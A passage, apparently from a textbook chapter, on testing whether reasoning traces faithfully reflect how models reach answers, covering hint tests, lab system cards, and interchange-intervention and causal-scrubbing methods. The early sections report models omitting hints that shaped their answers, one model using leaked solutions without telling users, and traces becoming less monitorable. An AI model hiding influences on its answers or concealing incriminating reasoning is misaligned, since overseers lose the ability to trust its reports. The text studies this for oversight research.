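Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested 11 models in December 2025. Without special instructions, the models mentioned hints in 20.7 per cent of trials. Rates ranged from 2 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 57 per cent for Qwen3-235B, which completed only 57 trials in the whole main experiment. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier figures of 25 and 39 per cent, because Mehta skipped the third step and counted every trial with a hint, whether or not the hint changed the answer. In one example, a false tag marks "General Development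 Plan" as the meaning of GDP. The model answers "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag, and Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint.

In the two of Mehta's conditions that didn't tell models to look for hints, the models left the hint unmentioned in 3,008 trials but chose the hinted option in only 382 of them. In the other seven-eighths, the hint didn't determine the answer. Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and 99.4 per cent of the replies in the first condition were yes. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models deliberately omitted the hint, but the question was still in the conversation, so a model could have found the hint only when asked about it.

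### What the laboratories report in 2026

Laboratories publish a system card, a report of their own tests, with each major model. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists no hint test. The closest test gives the model a coding task whose solution has leaked into its working files. In 70.1 per cent of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without telling the user. A leaked solution is a more realistic hint than a professor's opinion, but the test checks the final message and not the reasoning trace, so a model could fail even if its trace openly described using the leak.

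The same card includes a score for "unfaithful thinking", which it defines as behaviour in the trace that would surprise someone who had read only the model's visible output. Because this score compares two texts the model wrote, a model that left a hint out of both would score well.

OpenAI has shifted its focus from faithfulness to monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour with the help of the trace. It argues that full faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes 13 evaluations of three kinds, one of which relies on interventions. The company later added a filter to the intervention evaluations because random variation dominated some of the problems. Chance switches of answer cause the same trouble in a hint test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that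 monitorability was lower than for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that traces were less likely to contain incriminating information.

The hint test is harder to run on better models because it depends on the model following wrong hints, which better models do less often. When Zaman and Srivastava gave Llama 3.3 70B a subtle hint on 500 school science questions, it changed its answer on six.

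### Deciding whether a trace mentions the hint

Results depend on how researchers carry out the fourth step. Young (2026) ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young then applied three classifiers to 10,276 cases: a search for text patterns, a search backed up by a language model, and a separate language model as judge. The classifiers disagreed enough for Young to conclude that a single faithfulness percentage doesn't describe a fixed property of a model.

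Part of the disagreement is about what should count as reporting a hint. A model can repeat the hint in its trace only to reject it, or mention it at the end as a check on an answer it has already reached. Zaman and Srivastava therefore told their judge, a language model called gpt-oss-20b, to look for a statement that the hint influenced the answer. When Qwen3 32B switched to the professor's answer on the science questions, all 84 of its traces contained words from the hint, but the judge flagged 55 of them for not saying that the hint influenced the answer.

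The judge was also inaccurate, with a precision of 36 per cent and a recall of 31 per cent on 100 traces that people had labelled. The paper's error rates imply that people found 16 traces that reported the hint and the judge found 14, with only five in common. The judge matched the human labels on 80 traces, fewer than the 84 it would have matched by always answering "not reported". GPT-4o had a higher precision, at 80 per cent, but still missed 12 of the 16 traces that people had found.

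Since 14 is close to 16, the judge's overall rate may be about right even though its verdicts on individual traces are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava repeated their main comparisons using only traces without any words from the hint and found the same overall trends.

### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava tested five models with three types of hint. The first gave a professor's opinion, the second put the suggested answer in formatting tags as if it were part of the question's metadata, and the third used black squares to mark the correct option in the example questions and the suggested option in the real one. Of 9,863 answers that switched to the hinted option, the judge flagged 9,301 because their traces didn't report the hint.

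They object to calling those traces unfaithful, since any short text must leave things out. If what a trace includes is accurate, they call it incomplete. To support this, they gave the flagged traces two other tests. In one, they replace the trace with three dots, and the trace passes if the answer changes. In the other, they train the model to unlearn one step at a time, and the trace passes if unlearning any step changes the answer. The table gives their counts, summed across tasks and types of hint.

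| Model | Flagged traces | Accepted by the dots test | Accepted by the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 4,570 | 1,108 of 4,570 (24%) | 809 of 3,155 (26%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 745 | 302 of 745 (41%) | 304 of 400 (76%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,503 | 132 of 273 (48%) | 94 of 122 (77%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 890 | 32 of 890 (4%) | not tested |
| Qwen3 32B | 593 | 151 of 587 (26%) | not tested |

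Most of Llama 3 8B's flagged traces were excluded because they were empty or contained only end-of-text markers. The hint test had counted them as unfaithful, even though they contained no reasoning that could be unfaithful.

For the rest, the table shows that many flagged traces affect the answer, but not that they describe the computation accurately. For example, the professor's remark might lead a model to write that the hypotenuse is 15 and then add 5, 12 and 15 to get 32. Replacing the trace with dots might well change the answer, but the trace would still mislead anyone who wanted to know why the model had written 15.

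The test keeps only cases where adding the hint changed the answer, so the hint is more than a minor detail of the computation, even though Zaman and Srivastava are right that every trace omits something. By their own standard of forward simulation, a trace that argues for 32 passes if the reader has to predict the answer to the same prompt, but fails if the reader has to predict the answer after the professor's remark is deleted. People checking for bias often need the second prediction.

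Barez and colleagues note the objection and reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness "remains a dangerous risk". Their reply doesn't settle what to call an omission, but the name makes little difference to someone who relies on traces to find hidden influences, because the trace leaves out the influence either way.

### More attempts at the same question

If models leave out hints because they have to be selective, other traces for the same question might include them. Zaman and Srivastava measure this with faithful@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ traces reports the hint. They generated 128 traces per question. With $n$ for the number that switched to the hinted answer and $c$ for the number of those that reported the hint, the score for a question is

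$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that none of $k$ traces drawn from the $n$ report the hint. If ten traces switched and two of them reported the hint, faithful@1 is 0.2 and faithful@4 is $1 - 70/210 \approx 0.67$. The final score is the average over questions.

With the professor's hint, Gemma's score rose to nearly 0.9 at 16 traces, while the two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B passed 0.8 at 32 traces. With the metadata and black-square hints, the scores mostly stayed low however many traces the researchers drew. The main exceptions were Qwen3 32B and, on one task, Llama 3.2 3B.

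If models reported hints only by luck, the scores could grow very differently for different types of hint, because growth depends heavily on the starting rate. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the growth would be similar for every type, and they interpret the rising scores as incompleteness. In the single-trace test, Gemma reported the professor's hint in 324 of 1,821 cases, or 18 per cent. At that rate, sixteen independent attempts would include at least one report about 96 per cent of the time. For the metadata hint the rate was 15 in 2,927, and sixteen attempts would include one only 8 per cent of the time. Luck could therefore produce one steep curve and one that is almost flat.

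The paper's abstract also suggests that tight token limits explain much of the apparent unfaithfulness. The experiment didn't test this, because it drew more traces rather than longer ones, and Anthropic's finding that unfaithful traces were longer suggests otherwise. Faithful@k does show that a model that omits the professor in one trace can often mention him in another, but for someone who reads only one trace, the relevant rate is faithful@1.

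### Direct and indirect effects

A hint can influence the answer along either arrow of the graph introduced earlier. The model might copy the hinted option straight from the prompt, or the hint might change the trace and the trace then change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava separate the two by mixing prompts and traces. Write $x$ for the plain question and $c$ for the trace the model writes in response to it, $x_h$ for the question with the hint and $c_h$ for the trace the model writes when it sees the hint. The probability that the model gives the hinted answer is $p_h$. The natural direct effect adds the hint but keeps the original trace:

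$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}_x[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,].$$

The natural indirect effect keeps the plain question and swaps in the trace from the hinted run:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}_x[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,].$$

$\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over questions. Here are invented probabilities of answering 32 to the triangle question:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
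|---|---|---|
| Question without the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Question with the hint | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The direct effect is 0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15 and the indirect effect is 0.45 - 0.05 = 0.40. The total effect of the hint is 0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75, which is 0.20 more than their sum. The extra 0.20 arises because the hint and the changed trace reinforce each other, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

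The study used traces that didn't mention the hint, and the results differed by type:

- With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. It was often about as large as the direct effect. The direct effect was clearly larger for Gemma on two tasks, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two.
- With the metadata hint, the direct effect was usually larger. For Qwen3 32B the indirect effect was negative, so the trace it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.
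- With the black squares, the indirect effect was generally larger. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a subtle hint leaves more for the reasoning to do, while the metadata gives the answer away.

They conclude that traces which omit a hint can carry part of its influence and aren't purely after-the-fact rationalisation. The first claim is well supported, but the second is less certain because traces usually state their conclusion near the end. The hint alone could fix the model's answer at 32, and the model could then generate an argument for it that ends with "so the perimeter is 32 cm". Pasting that trace under the plain question would raise the probability of 32, producing a large indirect effect even though the argument was a rationalisation.

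### Moving hinted reasoning to a plain prompt

To avoid depending on the last line, Macar and colleagues transplanted the trace one sentence at a time. They gave a 14-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family MMLU questions, with and without a professor's hint that favoured a wrong option, and ran each version 100 times. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

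They then cut the trace after its first sentence, placed that sentence under the question without the hint, and let the model finish 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end of the trace. Because the hint is no longer in the prompt, the share of hinted answers at each point indicates how much of the bias comes from the text so far.

The share usually rose gradually over the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. The model also didn't immediately reject the reasoning when it was given that reasoning without the hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. Across their full set of traces, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, was 30 per cent less common when the prompt included a hint.

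The curve was bound to rise somewhat because the researchers chose traces that ended at the hinted answer, and a model that continues from nearly all of such a trace will usually reach the same answer, whatever led to it. The gradual slope is informative because the curve would have jumped if the model had committed to the answer at once and said so, or had written ordinary reasoning and swapped the answer in at the end. The result covers only 40 questions where the hint worked, for one model and one type of hint, and the metadata results above suggest that a blunter hint could bypass the trace.

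*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the hint goes unmentioned because the sentences in a trace mostly help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the professor may not help with that. On this account, the model can omit the hint without intending to hide it. Training could also teach a model to leave such information out, and the transplant experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

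### Mentioning a hint and using it

A trace passes the test if it mentions the hint, even if its other steps had no effect on the answer. A model could write "the professor says 32", follow with six lines of geometry, and take its answer from the first line. Changing a number in the geometry would then not change the answer. The hint test doesn't include such changes, so it can't show whether the other steps influenced the answer.

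A model may mention the hint in its trace without the mention affecting its answer. Jia and colleagues checked this in an arithmetic task where 75 per cent of the training hints were correct, so a model could score about 75 per cent by copying. They changed the hint's value either in the prompt or where the trace repeated it, for instance by flipping its sign or doubling it, and compared how much each change affected the answer. After training designed to make the answer depend on the trace, their models mentioned the hint much more often, and their answers also depended more on the copy in the trace. The increase in mentions alone could have been just a change in wording.

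Telling models to report hints can make their reports mean very little. When Mehta told models to check for hints and report them, they did so in every trial of the main experiment. When they got the same instruction but no hint, Mehta's program still counted them as reporting one in 68.2 per cent of 220 trials. Some of those may not have been false reports, because the program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata" and would have counted a reply of "I see no hints". In a separate experiment, the instruction lowered accuracy from 43.6 to 27.7 per cent and raised the rate at which models followed wrong hints from 29.5 to 53.2 per cent.

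A hint test also covers only influences that someone thought to plant. Researchers who study how models judge CVs vary the candidate's name because they already suspect bias by gender or ethnicity. Macar and colleagues note that traces virtually never mention such biases. If the model were reacting to the candidate's postcode instead, a test that changed only the name wouldn't detect it.

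## Swapping internal states between two inputs

Editing the text of a reasoning trace can't show whether the trace accurately describes the model's internal steps. To test whether the model internally computed the length of the triangle's hypotenuse, as its trace says, researchers have to find where its activations represent that length and change it there.

Researchers don't know in advance which activation values represent a hypotenuse of 10 in a given network, but they can get them by running the network on a triangle with legs of 6 and 8. They save the values at the place where the network is supposed to represent the hypotenuse, then insert them at the same place during a run on a triangle with legs of 5 and 12. If the guess about the place is right, the network's answer for the perimeter should change from 30 to 5 + 12 + 10 = 27.

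An interchange intervention replaces activations in a network's run on one input, the base input, with activations from its run on another, the source input. Activation patching is the broader practice of replacing activations during a run with any values.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) builds a general method on these swaps. Researchers first write their hypothesis as a causal model, a small set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. They then propose an alignment that pairs each variable with a part of the network's activations. Finally, they make the same swaps in the causal model and the network and compare the outputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where" because researchers specify an algorithm before looking for where the network implements it.

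The researchers supply the hypothesis, which may come from linguistics, psychology or how they would do the task themselves. Most of the networks in these experiments output a single label or number and write no explanation. If a network passes the test, the result supports the researchers' account of how it works. The result supports a reasoning trace only if someone has turned that trace into a causal model and tested it.

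### Adding three numbers

Geiger and colleagues explain the method with a network that takes three digits and outputs their sum. They suppose that it adds the first two digits and then adds the third:

```
X ──┐
    ├──> S1 ──┐
Y ──┘         ├──> S2 (output)
Z ─────> W ───┘
```

Here $S_1 = X + Y$, $W$ is a copy of $Z$, and $S_2 = S_1 + W$. The proposed alignment places $S_1$ at location $L_1$ in the network and $W$ at location $L_2$.

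In this example, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). For the base, the causal model computes $S_1$ = 1 + 2 = 3 and outputs 3 + 3 = 6. For the source, $S_1$ is 4 + 5 = 9. Putting that 9 into the base computation gives 9 + 3 = 12, since the last digit still comes from the base. To test the network, the researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6), saves the activation at $L_1$, and then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the saved activation in place of the original. If $L_1$ holds the first sum, the output must change from 6 to 12.

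Other outputs would point to other contents. The last column uses a slightly different source.

| What $L_1$ contributes to the output | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| The first digit | 9 | 9 |
| The sum of the first two digits | 12 | 12 |
| The sum of the last two digits | 12 | 13 |
| The sum of all three digits | 15 | 16 |

With the source (4, 5, 6), a network that adds the last two digits first also outputs 12, because 1 + 5 + 6 = 4 + 5 + 3. The swap that illustrates the method therefore can't separate two obvious hypotheses. The source (4, 5, 7) can, and this is why the method requires agreement on every pair of inputs. Write $a$ for the base, $a'$ for the source, $C$ for the causal model and $N$ for the network. The requirement is

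$$C^{S_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) = N^{L_1 \leftarrow a'}(a) \quad \text{for all } a \text{ and } a'.$$

The superscript means "with this part set to the value it has on $a'$". There are 1,000 possible inputs, so the equality covers a million ordered pairs. In 1,000 of these pairs the base and the source are the same, so the equality only requires the network to add correctly.

The same test has to succeed for $W$ and $L_2$. Geiger and colleagues say that no further tests are then needed, but this seems slightly too generous, because a researcher could also replace both locations at once, each from a different source. A network with a backup copy of the original digits might pass every test that replaces one location and still give the wrong output when both locations differ from the backup.

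The equality can hold even if $L_1$ contains other information. In a densely connected network, the third digit may well affect the activations at $L_1$, and someone could perhaps read it from them. But if all the swaps succeed, whatever $L_1$ contains about the third digit has no effect on the output.

### When a small model abstracts a large one

A causal model that passes all these tests is a constructive abstraction of the network. In words, each variable of the small model has its own group of neurons (a neuron is one of the numbers in an activation), and setting a group of neurons has the same effect as setting the matching variable. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, write it as

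$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x)).$$

$\mathcal{L}$ is the low-level model, here the network, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the small high-level model. The alignment map $\tau$ translates the network's activations into values of the small model's variables. On the left, the researcher intervenes on the network while it processes $x$ and then translates the result. On the right, the researcher translates the input and the intervention first, and then runs the small model. The two results must match for every input and for every intervention that has a counterpart in the small model.

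This can fail even when each variable is sensible. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, recounts an example from a 2017 paper that laid some of the mathematical groundwork. Experiments had found that raising a person's total cholesterol could either raise or lower the risk of heart disease. Two types of cholesterol have opposite effects on the risk, so "raise total cholesterol" doesn't specify a single intervention, and no rule connecting the total with the risk can be right. A variable in a hypothesis about a network can have the same fault if it combines activations that affect later layers differently.

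The small model can also be much simpler than the network. It can leave out connections between groups of neurons if those connections don't change the effects of the interventions.

### Does BERT compare phrases?

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on sentences in 2021, using a dataset called MQNLI (Multiply Quantified Natural Language Inference). The network has to classify pairs of sentences by whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A program generated the sentences from templates and labelled each pair with a known algorithm, which determines how the words in matching positions relate to each other, combines those results into relations between phrases, and continues up to the whole sentences. The researchers could therefore use this algorithm as a hypothesis about how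 a network might do the task.

The researchers used the hardest fair division of the data, where the training set contains only the minimum that a simple symbolic system would need to solve the rest. BERT, a language network already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, reached 88.5 per cent on the test set after further training on this task. A BiLSTM, an older design that reads text in both directions, reached 46.3 per cent. Both had scored above 99 per cent on the training set. BERT without its earlier training reached about 49 per cent, and a network that the researchers had previously built around the structure of these sentences reached 80.2 per cent.

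The researchers tested whether BERT had learned something like the labelling algorithm by using simplified versions of the algorithm, each keeping some of the relations between phrases. BERT's activations form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer, and any place in the grid might hold a given relation. For each candidate place, the researchers swapped the activations between pairs of examples. A sample of 1,000 examples gives a million ordered pairs.

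Many of those swaps are uninformative because the causal model predicts the same label before and after. Swapping a part of the network that has no effect on the answer would still match that prediction, as long as the network got the base example right. Geiger and colleagues therefore compared only impactful pairs, where the causal model predicts that the swap will change the label.

They found that BERT implemented parts of the algorithm's causal structure and that the BiLSTM showed none of it. This fits the idea that BERT did better because it had learned to compare phrases. However, the two networks differ so much in accuracy, design and earlier training that comparing them gives only weak evidence for any particular reason. A network that solved the task without comparing phrases would make a better comparison, and a later experiment produced one.

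### How much of the data does the explanation cover?

BERT's result was a partial success, so the researchers measured its extent. They treated each example as a point and joined two points if the swaps between them gave the answers the causal model predicted. A clique is a set of points in which every point is joined to every other, so the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network on the examples in a clique. The size of the largest clique measures how much of the data the explanation covers.

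The size of the largest clique can differ sharply from the share of swaps that succeed. If 1,000 examples fall into two groups of 500, and swaps work within each group but never between them, about half of all pairs succeed and the largest clique contains half the examples. If instead one pair in ten fails at random, 90 per cent of pairs succeed, but the largest clique would contain only about 60 examples. A network therefore scores higher on the clique measure when it follows the algorithm consistently on part of the data than when it follows it loosely everywhere.

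The largest clique gives the kind of graded measure of faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg asked for, because it identifies a set of inputs on which the explanation holds exactly.

An explanation that holds only within a clique of examples leaves the other examples unexplained. On those, the network might use a different algorithm, the same algorithm with the variable stored somewhere else, or a noisy version of it. Researchers also identify the clique's members from the results of the swaps, so they have no rule for deciding whether a new sentence belongs. If the members shared a property, such as containing no negation, researchers could state that as a rule and test it on new sentences. Without such a rule, a user can't tell whether the explanation applies to the network's decision on a new sentence.

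### Why finding the information isn't enough

Before these experiments, researchers usually studied a network's internal states by training a probe, a small classifier like the one Boppana and colleagues used. A successful probe shows that the information is present in those states, but the network may not use it.

Geiger and colleagues construct an addition network where this happens. From three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ it computes three internal numbers:

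$$h_1 = i + j, \qquad h_2 = i + j + k, \qquad h_3 = k.$$

Suppose a network that adds three digits outputs $h_2$ and ignores its other two internal states, $h_1$ and $h_3$. A probe on $h_1$ recovers the sum of the first two digits perfectly, and a probe on $h_3$ recovers the last digit perfectly. Replacing the 3 in $h_1$ with the 9 from (4, 5, 6) leaves the output for (1, 2, 3) at 6. The swap test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the network adds the first two digits and then the third, although the probe results together look like strong evidence for it.

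Attribution methods do better because they measure effects. Integrated gradients, one of the best known, starts from a reference input called a baseline and moves in a straight line to the actual input. Along the way it measures how much the output responds to small changes in each number. For an input $x$, a baseline $b$ and a network $F$, the score of the $i$th number is

$$(x_i - b_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

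Geiger and colleagues accept that this is a causal quantity, an average effect of increasing the number. But the score doesn't show what the number represents. In a network that works as hypothesised, $h_1 = x + y$, $h_2 = z$ and the output is $h_1 + h_2$. For the input (1, 2, 3), $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 3, although $h_1$ is a sum and $h_2$ is a copy of a digit. If the baseline sets both to zero, each gets a score of 3, because the output rises by 1 whenever either rises by 1.

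Swapping in values from (4, 5, 6) distinguishes $h_1$ from $h_2$, since replacing $h_1$ gives 9 + 3 = 12 and replacing $h_2$ gives 3 + 6 = 9. Someone could also compute integrated gradients on many inputs and notice that one score varies with the first two digits and the other with the third. They would then be testing a hypothesis about what each number means, which the swap method does directly.

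### Scoring a network that is always right

Researchers soon replaced the clique measure with a simpler one, interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the causal model predicts. When there are too many input pairs to try, they estimate it from a random sample. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) use a tiny network to show that interchange intervention accuracy can be imperfect even when ordinary accuracy is perfect.

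Their network decides whether two statements are both true. With true as 1 and false as 0, it computes two internal numbers from the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1. This gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. The hypothesis is that $h_1$ stands for the first statement and $h_2$ for the second.

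If we swap $h_1$ from the source (true, false) into the base (false, true), both statements count as true under the hypothesis, so the answer should be "true". But the new $h_1$ is 0.45 and the old $h_2$ is 0.5, which add up to 0.95, so the network answers "false". Each internal number normally gets a small contribution from the other statement, and the swap removes it.

Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in some such way, so the score is 81.25 per cent. But only eight of the 32 swaps should change the answer, so the score would still be 75 per cent if the hypothesis used two places with no effect on the output instead of $h_1$ and $h_2$. The network gets only four of the eight answer-changing swaps right. This is why the restriction to impactful pairs was useful. An accuracy over all pairs is hard to interpret without the score that an inert location would get.

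### Training a network to pass

Researchers can use a failed swap as a training example because the causal model gives the correct answer for it. Interchange intervention training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs after swaps match the causal model's. In the tiny network, one adjustment raised the score to 100 per cent. A perfect score can still leave some mixing of the variables, since each internal number still contained 0.05 times the other statement after the adjustment, although this no longer changed any answer.

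Geiger and colleagues also tried this on a puzzle with a grid of four handwritten digits. The digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. In training, certain digits never appeared in certain positions, and the test examples contained the missing combinations. The table gives results in per cent. "Data augmentation" means creating extra training examples by swapping parts of the images rather than internal states.

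| Training method | Correct answers, test | Successful swaps, training | Successful swaps, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 88.80 | 20.60 |
| Data augmentation | 90.90 | 98.90 | 92.00 |
| Swap training, same position only | 0.09 | 99.47 | 16.88 |
| Swap training, any position | 93.93 | 99.00 | 94.85 |

Swap training worked only when it included swaps between different positions in the grid, which taught the network to treat a 7 the same way wherever it appears. Without them, the network passed 99.47 per cent of swaps between training examples but only 16.88 per cent of swaps between test examples. Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore be high on one kind of input and much lower on another.

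They then returned to BERT and MQNLI, with a causal model that kept one variable, the relation between the two verb phrases. For instance, "happily eats some stale bread" entails "eats some bread". Training on swaps in the middle or later layers brought both the ordinary accuracy and the swap accuracy close to 100 per cent. A network trained with data augmentation also labelled the sentences almost perfectly, but its swap accuracy was very low.

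The earlier study lacked this comparison between two versions of the same network. Both solve the same task, but only one has the phrase relation at the tested location. The low score doesn't prove that the augmented network never computes the relation, because it could do so at another location or in a form that the swap doesn't capture.

### Variables spread across many neurons

Every test so far depends on a good guess about where the network represents each variable. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, an overview by members of the same group, notes that testing the wrong alignments between variables and neurons can miss structure that is present. Testing every alignment takes too long in a large network. The early method also assumed that each variable has its own set of neurons, but a variable can be spread across many neurons that each help represent several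 things.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with another network for deciding whether two statements are both true. It has two internal numbers, and it computes them by treating the inputs as a point on a plane and rotating that point by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is more than 1.8. The sum is about 1.88 for (true, true) and below 1.8 for every other input, so the network is always right.

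With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping the first statement should make the answer "true". Replacing $h_1$ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network answers "false". But if the researcher first rotates the pair of numbers back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives 1.88, and the answer is "true". The network does represent the two statements separately, but in directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

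Distributed alignment search finds such directions automatically. Write $R$ for a rotation and $D$ for a filter that keeps some coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The activation after a swap is

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big[(1 - D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big].$$

The method rotates both activations, takes the chosen coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back. The search starts with some rotation $R$, makes many swaps and adjusts $R$ to bring the outputs closer to the causal model's predictions. This resembles interchange intervention training, except that it changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a more general form, in which any learnable, invertible function can replace the rotation. This form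 also sets aside part of the transformed activation for information that doesn't affect behaviour.

The 2023 experiments included a task on four objects $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The network had to output whether $(w = x) = (y = z)$, which is true if both pairs match or neither does. The hypothesis was that the network computes whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Distributed alignment search found an alignment with 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy.

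It also got 100 per cent on sentence pairs that differed in one word, where the proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". On closer analysis, the researchers found that they could split the aligned activations into separate representations of the two words. They describe this as a "data structure" holding two word identities. In the task with four objects, they couldn't split the representation of a match into representations of the objects.

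The perfect score on the word task was therefore less informative than it seemed. If a location holds both words and a later layer compares them, swapping the whole location also swaps the result of the comparison. The addition example has the same weakness. If $L_1$ stored the digits 4 and 5 separately and a later layer added them, the swap would still produce 12 for the base (1, 2, 3) and would succeed for all million pairs. To find out whether the network has already added the digits at $L_1$, a researcher has to try swapping one digit without the other.

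In the original search, researchers must choose how many coordinates to assign to each variable and repeat the search for different sizes. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces this with a mask, a list of values between 0 and 1 that the search adjusts along with the rotation. With $n$ dimensions and $m$ variables, the work of choosing sizes becomes proportional to $m$ instead of $n \times m$. According to Zhang, this made the method practical for Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. On a simple numerical task, the method found true-or-false variables that still worked when the researchers varied the input and its context.

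A better search can also make a wrong hypothesis look right in more ways, and this becomes a serious problem when the alignment maps are flexible enough.

### Swaps that should change nothing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a hypothesis with swaps that should leave the network's behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is correct. In the addition example, the first two digits of (1, 2, 3) and (0, 3, 8) have the same sum. If $L_1$ holds only that sum, the network should still output 6 for (1, 2, 3) when its $L_1$ activation is replaced with the one from (0, 3, 8). If $L_1$ held the sum of the last two digits instead, the same swap would change the output to 12.

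Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of a network that checks whether either of the first two numbers in its input is more than 3. The hypothesis is that one activation checks the first number, another checks the second, a later one combines the results, and everything else is irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the test can replace the activation that checks the first number with its value on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both more than 3. It can replace the supposedly irrelevant parts with activations from any input. The test works backwards from the output, makes as many of these random replacements as the hypothesis permits, and compares the network's average performance with and without them.

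The main strength of this test is that it randomises everything the hypothesis treats as irrelevant. If the network gets its answer by a route the hypothesis leaves out, the replacements disrupt that route and performance falls. An ordinary interchange intervention leaves the rest of the network running on the base input, so other routes keep working.

Replacing activations with ones from other inputs also avoids some of the damage done by setting them to zero. Redwood Research argues that the relevant claim is usually that a component's information about the current input doesn't matter for the behaviour, and rarely that the component is completely unused. Substituting the component's activation from a random input keeps its values in their usual range but removes their connection to the current input.

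A vague hypothesis can pass because it permits hardly any replacements. For example, if it claims that every detail of every part of the network matters, almost nothing can be swapped, and performance will stay the same. Redwood Research proposes starting with broad hypotheses and making them more specific while tracking performance. For a small network that checks whether brackets are balanced, one such hypothesis was that two components check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal and that the sequence starts with an opening bracket, while a third checks that no closing bracket comes too early.

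Averages can also hide errors, since replacements might make the network worse on some inputs and better on others. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

### A common definition

These methods were developed separately, with their own terms and scores. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes them in one mathematical framework, in which activation patching, causal scrubbing and distributed alignment search each test whether some small causal model is an abstraction of the network. The framework also covers substitute models that imitate a network from outside, treating them as causal models that specify only an input and an output.

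The main mathematical obstacle was that earlier theories assigned each variable a separate group of neurons. An ordinary intervention sets a neuron to a fixed value, so it can't change one variable while preserving another that shares the same neurons. The framework allows an intervention to be a rule that edits the existing computation. The rotated swap is such a rule, because each neuron's new value depends partly on the value it would otherwise have had.

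Geiger and colleagues present the theory as a way to determine when a simple algorithm is a faithful interpretation of a network, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. The algorithm is perfectly faithful if it is an exact abstraction of the network. Approximate abstraction measures the degree of faithfulness by how far the algorithm's predictions are from what the network does under intervention.

The grade also depends on which inputs and interventions researchers include, and this choice can affect it as much as the network does. The network that scored 81.25 per cent over all 32 swaps scores 50 per cent over the eight that should change its answer, and both figures correctly measure how well the same hypothesis fits.

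## When a swap test passes for the wrong reason

The alignment map in a swap test can be any invertible function (one that loses no information), not just a rotation. A richer map can find variables that a simpler one misses, but it can also find variables that aren't there. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if researchers put no limit on the map, then under mild conditions every network passes the test for every algorithm that solves the same task.

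### A map that does the work itself

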